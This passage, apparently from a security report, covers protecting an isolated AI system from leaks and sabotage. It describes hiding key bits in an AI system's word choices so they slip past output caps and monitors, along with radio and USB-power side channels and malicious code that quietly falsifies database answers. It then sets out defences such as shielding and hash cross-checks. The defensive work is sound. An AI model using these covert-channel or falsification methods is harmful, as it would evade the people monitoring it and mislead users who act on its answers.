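The Velvet Ant case shows how hard cleaning up can be without preparation. The group had replaced the programs that check passwords, and Centrum.cz's *Čínští hackeři pronikli do sítě bez přístupu k internetu* reports that a mistake in replacing them with clean versions could have locked the administrators out. The isolated machines couldn't download clean copies, and the investigators had to build a replica of the infrastructure and test each step there. An isolated AI system should therefore have clean images on write-protected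 storage from the start, and staff should practise rebuilding from them.

### Slow leaks and sabotage

Malicious code with access to the answers can leak information without sending anything extra. It could encode one bit in each choice between "begin" and "start", or between two ways of ordering a list. With ten such choices per answer, a 32-byte key would fit into 26 answers. The attacker needs someone who sees those answers, perhaps an ordinary user or a reader of published results. The bandwidth cap does not prevent this because the answers stay the same length. The SL5 draft recommends monitoring for hidden messages, but natural wording varies so much that a careful sender would be hard to detect. Coded fields and fixed sentence templates leave far fewer choices, but make the answers less useful.

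Hardware can also leak data through its radio emissions and power use. In 1943, engineers at Bell Labs recovered about three-quarters of the messages from an army cipher centre across the street by picking up its machines' radio emissions, according to Hindustan Times. Ahmed (2026), in *SPECTER Attack Uses USB Power Signals to Leak Data From Air-Gapped PCs*, describes a demonstration in which malicious code sent data by controlling the power to USB ports, which changed how a connected phone charged. ESET found no confirmed use of such methods in real attacks and advises defending against USB drives first. That is sensible for most organisations, but a state with a $1 billion budget might use these methods once the easier routes are closed. The SL5 draft requires radio shielding, filtered power and no wireless devices.

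Limits on outgoing data don't prevent sabotage, because it doesn't need to send anything out. Malicious code on the database machine can delete records or return a false one whenever a biologist asks about a certain protein. If it changes one answer in a thousand, users may blame ordinary errors in the data. There are too few past cases to show how likely such sabotage is. All 17 sets of malware that ESET studied were built for some form of spying, and at least one was also used for sabotage. An isolated AI system whose users act on its answers is a more tempting target for sabotage than an archive of diplomatic documents.

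To make sabotage harder, a separate machine could fetch the same record numbers for each answer from a protected, read-only snapshot and compare the hashes. This would expose a database machine that returned altered records, but it would not detect missing records or false ones that were already in the approved release. Running the search on a second system with a different index builder would catch some omissions. For the few answers that affect people's safety, biologists should also confirm them in a laboratory or with a source that doesn't depend on the same database.
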